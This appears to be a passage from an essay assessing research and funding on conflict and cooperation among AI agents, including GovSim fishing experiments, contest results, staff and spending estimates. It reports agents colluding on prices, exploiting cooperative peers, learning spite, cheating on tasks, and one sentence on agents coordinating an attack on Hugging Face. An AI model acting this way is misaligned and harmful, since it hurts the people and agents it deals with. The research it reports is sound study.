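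In the final round, the five best entries played one another and the baseline. The baseline came fifth of six, ahead of only the entry that had led the first round. The winner had placed fourth in the first round.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Agents did worse in situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. This is slightly worrying in a cooperation contest, because an agent that can persuade others to join a fair deal may also be able to talk them into an unfair one.

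Several teams also said that their agents had scored much higher during practice than in the final, so overfitting may have been a problem again. There were only 14 final scenarios, and the small model sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. The scores are weak evidence about the agents that companies sell in 2026. Running the same scenarios on current models would be more informative than studying the 2024 ranking further.

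*The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024*, from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, lists $10,000 in prizes for the contest and $2,000 for a weekend event beforehand. The full cost was surely higher. Google DeepMind would almost certainly have kept developing the Concordia software without the contest, and it released a second version in August 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The contest's contribution was to get dozens of people to test their ideas on the same problems, which few of them would otherwise have had a reason to do.

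### Fishing without emptying the lake

The foundation granted Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington $293,574 to research how self-interested agents develop norms of cooperation. The research involves GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024).

In GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they secretly choose how much to catch, then find out what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses.

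If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left over grow back to 100, and each agent has 120 tons after a year. If each catches 20 tons, the lake is empty after a month and each ends up with 20. A selfish agent therefore benefits from the group's restraint, although it would gain by catching a little more than the others. Two other versions of the game use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

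Most of the models failed immediately. GPT-4o did best and sustained the resource for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never sustained it that long.

Piatti and colleagues found that the four best models overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not talk to each other. Reminding agents what would happen if everybody took more than a sustainable share extended survival by an average of four months. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had already learned to share, the number of successful runs fell from 8 in 15 to 5 in 15.

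The reminder worked without making the agents less selfish, which suggests many of them had failed to think through the consequences of overfishing. Companies already spend heavily on making models reason better, so they may fix this part of the problem without donors' help. The greedy newcomer is a harder problem and closer to AI conflict, because better reasoning might also help it exploit the others.

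*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with a few runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for the full year in every run. The smaller GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents could persuade a single GPT-4o-mini agent to catch less, and the fishery survived. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake collapsed before the agents could talk.

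Curvo and colleagues also replaced the fish with household rubbish that the agents had to clear away. The mathematics was the same, but most of the models that had emptied the lake now kept the house livable for the full year. A GovSim score therefore depends partly on how the problem is described, and a model that passes may still fail when a similar problem comes up in a real business.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), by Gregory Rehm of Meta, presents a tougher version with newer models. Each agent needs seven units of fish in every round, and an agent that falls short and has no savings drops out permanently. A run succeeds only if it lasts 12 rounds and no agent starves. With plenty of fish, groups built on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, succeeded in 21 of 40 runs (52.5 per cent).

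That is almost exactly GPT-4o's result from 2024, but it doesn't show that models have stopped improving, because the rules are harder and the eight models weren't among the most capable available when they were tested. When the agents could write laws as computer code and vote on them, they succeeded in 30 of 40 runs. The improvement could be luck, since it is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six comparisons.

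When the lake could sustainably feed only four of the five agents, the laws barely helped, and one run in 40 succeeded. Agents often proposed laws to expel a member and then voted them down. In a separate test, they approved a law 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the agent the law would remove immediately, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Agents might therefore agree to harm a member of their group mainly because they can't tell from the ballot who it will be.

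Other researchers have taken up GovSim quickly, which is the best evidence of its value. In 2026 alone, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) added elected leaders, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) looked at agents with unequal power, and *Theory of Scene* (2026) removed the conversations. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied how relationships between agents affect their decisions in groups of three and five.

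The foundation can take little credit for the original simulation. The first deadline of its 2024 open call was in January, and the GovSim paper appeared in April. German, Swiss and American public funders and a Swiss foundation also funded the research. The grant more likely paid for later work.

### A deal between similar agents

One result from FOCAL, the Carnegie Mellon laboratory, improves on the earlier example of two companies whose programs keep a deal only with exact copies of themselves.

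In *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and three colleagues considered two agents that can't read each other's code. Each agent sees only one number, which measures roughly how different they are. It can then cooperate if the number is low and defect if the number is high.

Suppose each company earns 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if both break it. A company that breaks the deal alone earns 4, and the other gets nothing. If company A secretly switches to an agent that always breaks the deal, the number rises enough to alert B's agent with probability r. A then earns 1 with probability r and 4 otherwise, or

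r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r

on average. This is less than the 3 it would have earned honestly whenever r is above 1/3. So even a rather poor detector can make honesty pay, provided that it rarely raises false alarms.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, giving agents a single number for how different they are allows all the cooperation they could achieve by reading each other's code in full. In experiments, agents also learned to cooperate this way with simple methods. The result matters because many future agents may be copies or close variants of a few companies' models. But two sellers' agents could use the same rule to keep their prices high, with each cutting its price only if the other seemed likely to.

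The cost of this theorem is hard to estimate, and no company is known to have used it. Conitzer and Oesterheld had published together on safe Pareto improvements in 2021, before FOCAL's grants began, so they would probably have done some research of this kind anyway. FOCAL gave them more time and students for it.

### When a milder conflict makes things worse

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has worked for years on safe Pareto improvements, which are meant to leave nobody worse off. This is hard to achieve. In the earlier game of Chicken over a delivery slot at a port, the agents clashed in one dispute out of a hundred, and both companies lost 10 in each clash.

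Now suppose the port changes its rules so that when both agents hold firm, both ships go to the back of the queue and each company loses only 2. Holding firm is now less dangerous, so the agents will do it more often. If the other agent holds firm with probability q, giving way is worth −q and holding firm is worth (1 − q) − 2q, or 1 − 3q. These are equal when q is 1/2.

| Situation | How often they clash | Cost of a clash to each | Average result for each |
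|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 1 in 100 | 10 | −0.1 |
| Milder clash, agents behave as before | 1 in 100 | 2 | −0.02 |
| Milder clash, agents adapt | 1 in 4 | 2 | −0.5 |

The milder clash leaves both companies five times worse off if their agents adapt to it. The change is safe only if the agents keep bargaining as though a clash still meant a loss of 10. Each company would also want proof that the other's agent was doing this, because an agent that secretly adapted could exploit one that didn't.

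A company can't simply tell its AI to avoid costly fights. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it improved its understanding in 2025 of when AI systems wouldn't use safe Pareto improvements by default, and of when efforts to promote them might backfire. It also began drafting policies to propose to AI companies.

No company is known to have adopted any of these ideas, and outsiders can't judge the quality of much of CLR's research because it is private. The work is valuable only if somebody eventually uses it, but CLR has a stronger case than most grant recipients that nobody else would have done it. AI companies have little commercial reason to study extortion between future superhuman systems, and few academics outside FOCAL work on the subject.

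### Does training make AI systems spiteful?

CLR has used the foundation's £74,344 grant to study whether an AI system could learn to want others to do badly. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the project examines whether a model whose training data contains many examples of behaviour that fits a certain goal is more likely to acquire that goal when developers later train it with rewards.

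The second part of the project trains models on constant-sum games, which reward selfish and spiteful systems equally. A little algebra shows why. Suppose two players divide 10 points. The AI system gets x and its opponent gets 10 − x. If the system values each point its opponent loses at s points of its own, the outcome is worth

x − s(10 − x) = (1 + s)x − 10s

to it. Whether s is zero or very large, the system does best by making x as big as possible, so its play doesn't reveal its motives.

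The difference between a selfish system and a spiteful one would show up in a different test, where the system chooses between 5 points for each player and 4 for itself with none for the other. A selfish system takes the first option. A spiteful system that subtracts s points for each point the other player gets values the first option at 5 − 5s and the second at 4, so it takes the second if s is more than 0.2.

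When CLR wrote its review of 2025, it hadn't published the project's results, and Mia Taylor, who held the grant, had left. So the project hasn't yet shown whether such training produces spite in practice, and its value depends heavily on whether the results are published. A clear negative result would also be useful, because it would let funders worry less about the many games in which AI systems learn by beating opponents.

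Contests can reward spiteful behaviour. A team that wants to come first gains as much from lowering its closest rival's score as from raising its own, even if the games allow plenty of cooperation. In July 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a post about designing competitions without spiteful incentives.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) came closest to changing a company's models through its newer research on personas, most of which isn't about conflict. It led work on "inoculation prompting", in which a trainer openly asks for bad behaviour while a model learns from bad examples, so that the model is less likely to behave badly when nobody asks. CLR says Anthropic found the technique effective at stopping models that learn to cheat on tasks from becoming malicious more generally. But Anthropic did some of its research at the same time as CLR, so it might well have developed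 the technique without CLR's work.

### A list of risks reaches Brussels

In February 2025, the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and 43 co-authors. The paper sorts failures into three types according to the agents' objectives.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Two rescue drones search the same house and miss the next one |
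| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Two companies' agents carry out threats that hurt both |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people don't want them to | Sellers' agents keep prices high |

Hammond and colleagues also listed seven factors that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency and multi-agent security. Two of them, information asymmetries and commitment problems, are recognisable from Fearon's explanations for war.

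The classification is useful because the problems have different remedies. Better communication would help the rescue drones, but it would also help the sellers fix prices. A company that tested its agents only for how well they cooperate could make collusion worse while solving miscoordination.

The report probably cost little compared with the grants to university laboratories, because the foundation's own staff did much of the work. Most of the authors worked elsewhere. They include many of the field's leading researchers, so citations from within the field are weak evidence of how far the report's influence has spread. For example, Smith and colleagues cite it in their paper on the Concordia contest, but at least four of them also helped write the report.

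The European Union's code of practice is better evidence of the Cooperative AI Foundation's influence. The code is a voluntary guide to help companies that make general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. In 2024 the foundation presented a short version of its draft report to the people writing the code and joined their working groups on classifying and reducing risks. The foundation says that later drafts included most of the multi-agent risks it had proposed.

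The final code of July 2025 lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that companies should consider. These are the report's three types of failure. The close match makes it likely that the foundation influenced the wording, although many other people helped write the code and some might have raised the subject anyway.

It's less clear that the wording has changed what companies do, since Anderson found almost no multi-agent tests in their safety documents more than a year later. Companies may be slow to respond, or they may think they can address a topic mentioned briefly in a long list with a single sentence.

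The joint call of June 2026 also cites the report. This is partly self-citation, because the foundation is one of the call's partners, but the foundation is a small charity and the other partners are unlikely to have supported a $10 million call only for its sake. The call includes many of the report's topics but gives little attention to conflict, one of the three main types of failure.

Of the seven projects, the report probably depended most on the foundation. The project involved bringing 44 people together and then taking their conclusions to officials in Brussels, which a university department has little reason to pay for. Without the foundation, individual researchers would still have written about parts of the subject, and Google DeepMind's researchers published their own account of risks from networks of agents ten months after the report. The foundation has also given 373,000 Swedish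 kronor, about £29,000, to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to study what interacting AI agents could mean for international security. The institute aims to raise the subject with diplomats, so any effect will take longer to see.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The foundation's first impact report, published in March 2025, covers all its work through the end of 2024. Tilli explains that the report mostly describes activities and the reasons for expecting them to matter, because it was too early to judge long-term effects. Tilli also sees "many early indications" that the work is promising.

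The seven highlights that Tilli lists are mostly events, programmes and grants. The only evidence of results comes from surveys of people who attended two of the events. None of the highlights is a change in an AI system or in how a company tests one.

In a few years it will be clear which projects had effects, but not which of them needed the foundation's money. Suppose Kleiman-Weiner had an 80 per cent chance of finding other funding for the research on norms. The foundation would need to make five such grants, costing about $1.5 million in total, to add an average of one project that wouldn't otherwise exist. The other four grants would free other funders to support something else, which is unlikely to be AI safety if the funder is a government science agency.

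The foundation could replace some of this guesswork with evidence by asking the promising applicants who didn't get a grant in its 2024 open call whether they did the research anyway and who paid for it. If half of them did, at least half of the winners would probably have done their research without the foundation's money too, since the strongest proposals are usually the easiest to fund elsewhere.

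## How the field's share of AI safety money and people has changed

Spending on conflict and cooperation among advanced AI systems (the inner circle) roughly tripled between 2020 and 2025, from about $1.2 million a year to about $3.5 million. Spending on technical AI safety as a whole grew about tenfold, so the inner circle's share fell from around 4 per cent to around 1 per cent. The safety of interacting agents in general (the middle circle) did much better once large funders arrived in 2026. All of these are estimates with wide margins of error.

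### How many people work on AI safety

The equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff worked on AI safety in 2025, according to *Field Building Analysis*, an online reference page. Around 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy and other non-technical subjects. These figures are totals of staff numbers guessed from the websites and publications of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The count is rough. It lists one organisation twice, with 10 people and then with 40, and includes only 85 technical staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined.

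A companion page, *Safety Research & Resources*, gives totals of 400 for 2022 and 1,100 for 2025 and a growth rate of 25 per cent a year, but going from 400 to 1,100 in three years takes growth of 40 per cent a year. The 2022 count most likely left out organisations that the later one included. The page also cites an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, that several thousand people work on major AI risks if researchers at large companies and universities are included.

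The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* instead estimates staff for each research agenda. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry. Their ranges add up to roughly 1,100 to 2,800 FTEs, plus more than 500 people at AI companies who adjust models' behaviour after the main training. The sum counts some people more than once because they appear under several agendas. But the disagreement with the figure of 600 is mostly about whether to include company engineers and academics who don't call their work AI safety.

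A reasonable estimate for 2020 is 150 to 250 technical staff. *Field Building Analysis* puts growth in technical staff at 21 per cent a year, and working back five years from 600 at that rate gives about 230. The organisations in the count that already existed in 2020 have about 150 technical staff between them.

### The field's share of the people

The 2025 review's "Multi-agent first" section covers six agendas, with 40 to 65 FTEs. Only two are mainly about how AI systems interact with one another.

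| Agenda in the 2025 review | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 10–15 |
| Aligning to context (fitting AI to human practices and institutions) | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | 5–10 |
| Aligned to who? (whose values AI should follow) | 5–15 |
| Aligning what? (treating markets, cultures and institutions as things to align) | 5–10 |

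Even the figures for theory and tools may overlap, because seven of the nine people named under tools also appear under theory. They include Conitzer, Oesterheld and Critch.

A sensible minimum for the inner circle in 2025 is the 10 FTEs for theory. The maximum is 35, which assumes that the 42 academics in the earlier generous count spend two-thirds of their time on the subject (28 FTEs) and adds about four researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and three elsewhere. For the inner and middle circles together, the minimum is the 20 FTEs for theory and tools. The maximum is the full 65, which includes some people who study other things but allows for company researchers whom the review missed.

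CLR had about ten staff in 2020. If half to three-quarters of their work was on conflict, that makes five to eight FTEs. Academics and DeepMind researchers might have added one to seven more, and the middle circle another two to ten, though both of these ranges are guesses.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 150–250 FTEs | 600 FTEs |
| Inner circle | 6–15 FTEs | 10–35 FTEs |
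| Inner and middle circles | 8–25 FTEs | 20–65 FTEs |
| Inner circle's share | 2–10% | 2–6% |
| Share of both circles | 3–17% | 3–11% |

Each lowest share is the smallest estimate for the circle divided by the largest total, and each highest share is the largest estimate divided by the smallest total. The ranges overlap so much that the true share could have risen, but a modest fall is more likely. If the total for 2025 is 2,000, every share in that column falls by 70 per cent. The total for 2020 would then also need to be higher, because companies already employed people to improve their models' behaviour.

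As a rough check, the count of organisations lists only two groups as working on multi-agent alignment, Conitzer's with eight people and the startup Softmax with three. Together they are just under 2 per cent of technical staff, at the bottom of the range for 2025.

### How much money AI safety receives

The best figures come from Coefficient Giving, the largest donor. It says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

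*Field Building Analysis* puts total philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since Coefficient Giving includes security and some of its commitments cover several years. But the estimate is probably too low.

The yearly reviews give less information about funding than about staff. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) aimed to show funders what had already received money and how much, but reports that this was difficult. The 2025 edition names funders for many agendas but rarely gives amounts.

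The total for 2020 has to be estimated from the number of staff. CLR's 2021 budget was $1.83 million for about 14 people, or about $130,000 each. If the average cost per person across the field was between $100,000 and $200,000, 150 to 250 people cost $15 million to $50 million. This is plausible for a field in which even promising programmes began very small. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), its first grant in 2019 to the programme that became MATS was $250,000.

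At $130,000 a person, CLR's ten staff cost about $1.3 million in 2020, of which $0.7 million to $1 million went to conflict research. Other grants might bring funding for the inner circle to $2 million, and including the middle circle might bring the total to $3 million.

The inner circle's spending in 2025 had four main parts. The estimates for CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation start from their 2024 accounts, because later accounts weren't available.

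| Inner circle, 2025 | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLR | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | A quarter to a half of about $3 million |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $0.8 million | $1.8 million | Roughly a third to four-fifths of $2.2 million |
| FOCAL, the Carnegie Mellon laboratory | $0.7 million | $1.2 million | Its grants divided by their length |
| Other grants | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | A guess, including the Toronto project |
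| Total | $2.5 million | $5 million | |

The middle circle adds perhaps $1 million to $3 million. Neither the parts nor the total includes AI companies' own spending, because the companies don't publish it.

Coefficient Giving's grantees take time to spend what they receive, so their spending on AI safety in 2025 probably lay between its commitments for 2024 and 2025. Other donors may have added up to $100 million, which would put total spending at $200 million to $450 million.

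### What changed in 2026

New commitments are a better guide to 2026 than spending, because little of the money from most of the year's large grants has been spent. The joint call offers up to $10 million. About a quarter of its specific topics concern conflict or cooperation between agents, so $1 million to $3 million might go to the inner circle. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is worth about $65 million, but only one of its first nine projects is mainly about strategy.

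| New commitments in 2026 | Inner circle | Inner and middle circles |
|---|---|---|
| Joint call | $1–3 million | $10 million |
| Scaling Trust | $1–5 million | $16–65 million |
| CLR and smaller grants | $0.5–2 million | $1–3 million |
| Total | $2.5–10 million | $27–78 million |

Commitments to AI safety in 2026 should total between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion, including Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, Scaling Trust, the joint call and other donors. The field's shares of AI safety money are then as follows.

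| | Spending in 2020 | Spending in 2025 | New commitments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $15–50 million | $200–450 million | $1.1–1.3 billion |
| Inner circle's share | 1–13% | 0.6–2.5% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Share of both circles | 2–20% | 0.8–4% | 2–7% |

The last column counts commitments, which may take years to become spending, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. Its figures depend most on how much of Scaling Trust counts as safety research on interacting agents. Both circles together get up to 7 per cent of the year's new money if all of it counts, and about 1 per cent if it is all treated as cryptography and commercial infrastructure instead.

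The inner circle's share depends less on that choice than on grants that nobody has sorted by subject. Coefficient Giving supports CLR, and the 2025 review lists it as a funder of tools for aligning multiple AIs. If 1 per cent of its 2026 commitments went to conflict and cooperation between AI systems, that would be $10 million, as much as the highest estimate in the table. Even then, the inner circle's share would be below 2 per cent.

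### $160 million for alignment

In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved a $160 million grant that was larger than all known donor pledges for multi-agent safety since 2020 combined. The grant, the funder's largest for AI safety to date, is for Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous methods for aligning AI. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms the total and lists $108 million as certain and $52 million as dependent on hiring and computing needs.

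Even the certain part of the grant is more than seven times what Macroscopic promised the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2021. The full grant would pay for about 70 years of the foundation's work at its 2024 rate of spending, and is 16 times the most that the joint call can award.

Resolution also got its money faster, with its grant confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with the funder. By early December, applicants to the joint call had waited about four months, and no list of winners was public. An open competition is bound to take longer than a grant to one team the funder already believes in. But a field can't easily attract money on this scale through such a grant unless it has a well-known leader who wants to hire dozens of people, and Conitzer's laboratory probably had room for about ten.

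Some of Resolution's money might reach multi-agent researchers anyway. The part of its funding that is certain includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers. Resolution also plans to build tools that let AI systems do part of the theoretical work. If those tools can prove theorems about oversight, they may also be able to prove theorems about threats and bargaining.

### What experts thought was promising

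Funders could be right to give the field so little if it isn't important or if money wouldn't help. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers about both in *Expert Survey*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the survey from December 2024 to March 2025. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers on the subjects it covered, and 53 took part. Respondents chose categories they knew about and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements about research areas within them. One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

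O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. Of the 105 areas, 76 had enough ratings to rank.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 8 |
| Safety and emergent abilities in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 11 |
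| Transparency, information asymmetries and communication | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 16 |
| Detecting and preventing collusion | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 | 17 |
| Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 | 18 |
| Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 3.00 | 3.75 | 11.25 | 56 |
| Human–AI interaction and collaboration | 3.20 | 3.50 | 11.20 | 57 |
| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 2.80 | 3.50 | 9.80 | 64 |

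The top six rows belong to a category called "Multi-agent interactions", and all six reached the top quarter. The bottom three belong to "Cooperative AI and mechanism design". The categories don't separate work on agents going wrong from work on cooperative AI, so the rankings don't show that experts value only the former. The top-ranked multi-agent area includes measuring spite and resistance to coercion, which are central to AI conflict research. The transparency area includes whether agents cooperate because they recognise that they are similar, the subject of Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem.

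Experts gave low ratings to designing incentives and contracts to make agents cooperate. They thought $10 million would help almost as much there as in several higher-ranked areas, but they doubted that success would prevent many disasters. People who choose to rate a category usually work in it and have a reason to rate it highly, so their low ratings are stronger evidence than their high ones.

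The results are sensitive to individual ratings because only four to seven people rated each of the nine areas. If one of the seven who rated the importance of multi-agent metrics had scored it two points lower, the area would have dropped from 7th to 14th. The survey also favours problems that researchers can make progress on within two years, which suits a new test for today's agents better than theory about bargaining between superhuman systems. Such theory might be very important and still show no measurable progress by 2027.

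O'Brien and colleagues advised funders to pay for multi-agent testbeds within two years, as part of a package costing under $10 million. A year later, the partners in the joint call put testbeds first on their agenda. But the respondents weren't asked how much money each area already received, so the ranking doesn't directly measure neglect.

### Applying the formula to real figures

By the neglectedness formula, importance divided by spending, a dollar for the inner circle does as much good as a dollar for the rest of AI safety when

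importance of inner circle / importance of the rest = spending on inner circle / spending on the rest.

Using figures near the middle of the ranges, the right-hand side is as follows.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the inner circle | $1.2 million | $3.5 million |
| Spending on the rest of technical AI safety | $29 million | $297 million |
| Ratio | 1 to 24 | 1 to 85 |

In 2020, a donor should have preferred to give the next dollar to the inner circle if they thought that conflict and cooperation among advanced AI systems mattered at least 1/24 as much as all other AI safety problems combined. By 2025, that threshold had fallen to 1/85. By this measure, the inner circle has become more neglected relative to the rest of AI safety, even though its budget has tripled.

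This assumes that research on single systems does nothing to reduce conflict. Suppose one dollar in ten spent on the rest of AI safety is as useful for preventing conflict as a dollar spent on it directly, which is plausible if better ways to detect deception also help agents trust each other. Effective spending on the inner circle would be about $33 million, and conflict would have to matter about a ninth as much as everything else. If one dollar in a hundred carried over, the ratio would be about 1:46, compared with 1:85 with no carry-over.

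The formula also assumes that someone can spend extra money well. In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation couldn't find enough good projects for its existing budget. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is its staff's time and that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. More money for the inner circle would therefore do the most good if spent on training or hiring researchers.

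### Did the need grow faster than the money?

The inner circle's spending has tripled since 2020, so an extra dollar is as valuable now as it was then only if AI conflict has become about three times as important.

The middle circle needs a larger increase. If the 2026 commitments to the middle and inner circles total about $45 million and the recipients spend the money over three years, the two circles will receive about $15 million a year, roughly nine times as much as in 2020. The need for that research could easily have grown ninefold too. In 2020 almost no company let AI agents deal with strangers on its behalf. By 2026 OpenAI's agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face over several days, and Coefficient Giving was citing the rise of agentic coding as one reason to spend faster.

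It is much less clear that the danger of threats and war between AI systems has grown at the same rate. The number of agents is a poor measure of that danger, because two agents that control rival armies could do far more damage in a conflict than a million that book restaurants. The best argument that the danger has grown is that powerful AI now seems closer. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before and says many experts think it could arrive within a few years. If the theory of AI conflict takes ten years to mature, shorter timelines make the theory more urgent but also less likely to be ready in time.

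### Is the field still neglected?

People who say the field is neglected can point to almost every figure above. The inner circle gets about 1% of AI safety spending, and one alignment group got more in 2026 than donors have promised for multi-agent safety in six years. The survey's respondents rated multi-agent research highly for both importance and tractability, which makes it hard to argue that funders are avoiding a subject experts consider hopeless. But a small share doesn't prove neglect, because it would also be right for a subject that needed twenty good theorists and already had fifteen.

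A narrower claim is that agent safety now has funding but AI conflict research doesn't. Institutions outside the original group of advocates have adopted the wider subject. Schmidt Sciences includes multi-agent risks in one of the three aims of an alignment research agenda. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) comes with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, and "Multi-Agent Stability" is one of its ten principles. New commitments to the inner circle in 2026 were at most a few times its yearly spending, whereas those to the two circles together were several times larger than any before.

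This claim fits the evidence best, although the two subjects overlap more than it suggests. Researchers with a testbed built to study collusion can also use it to test whether agents carry out threats, and may well do so. Funders could encourage this cheaply by asking every team whose testbed they fund to include a few scenarios in which bargaining fails. The claim is stronger for theory, most of which the joint call excludes.

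Others think the low share is correct because aligning single systems has to come first. If developers can't control what a powerful AI system wants, a treaty between two such systems may not help the people they were supposed to represent. Resolution doesn't discuss multi-agent research, but its case for urgency supports this view. It argues that AI companies are building superintelligence quickly and may succeed within a few years, and that research outside those companies is too slow and too poorly funded to keep up.

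Even if conflict research matters only when alignment succeeds, though, that doesn't by itself justify a share of 1 per cent. Suppose alignment has an even chance of success, and conflict research is worth a tenth as much as alignment research if alignment succeeds and nothing if it fails. The expected importance of conflict research is then 1/20 of alignment's, well above the threshold of 1/85. Clifton would also deny that conflict research is worth nothing if alignment fails, because developers might still be able to prevent a badly aligned system from being spiteful.

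The argument is more convincing if aligned AI systems could solve the problem of conflict themselves. They might be much better than people at designing treaties and checking that others keep them, so paying scarce human researchers to work on the problem now would be wasteful. This resembles Christiano's view in 2020 that aligned AI would leave most of the remaining work to institutions. The argument is serious, and it is stronger now that AI systems can do useful theoretical research.

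The argument is weakest on timing. Companies are choosing the protocols, training methods and negotiating habits that their agents will use before anyone has shown that those agents are aligned, and an AI system that has committed itself to a threat may be unable to take advice from a wiser one. A donor who accepts the argument in full should therefore still pay for work that can't wait, such as keeping spite out of training and preventing agents from locking in dangerous commitments. At the inner circle's present size, that work could take up most of its budget.
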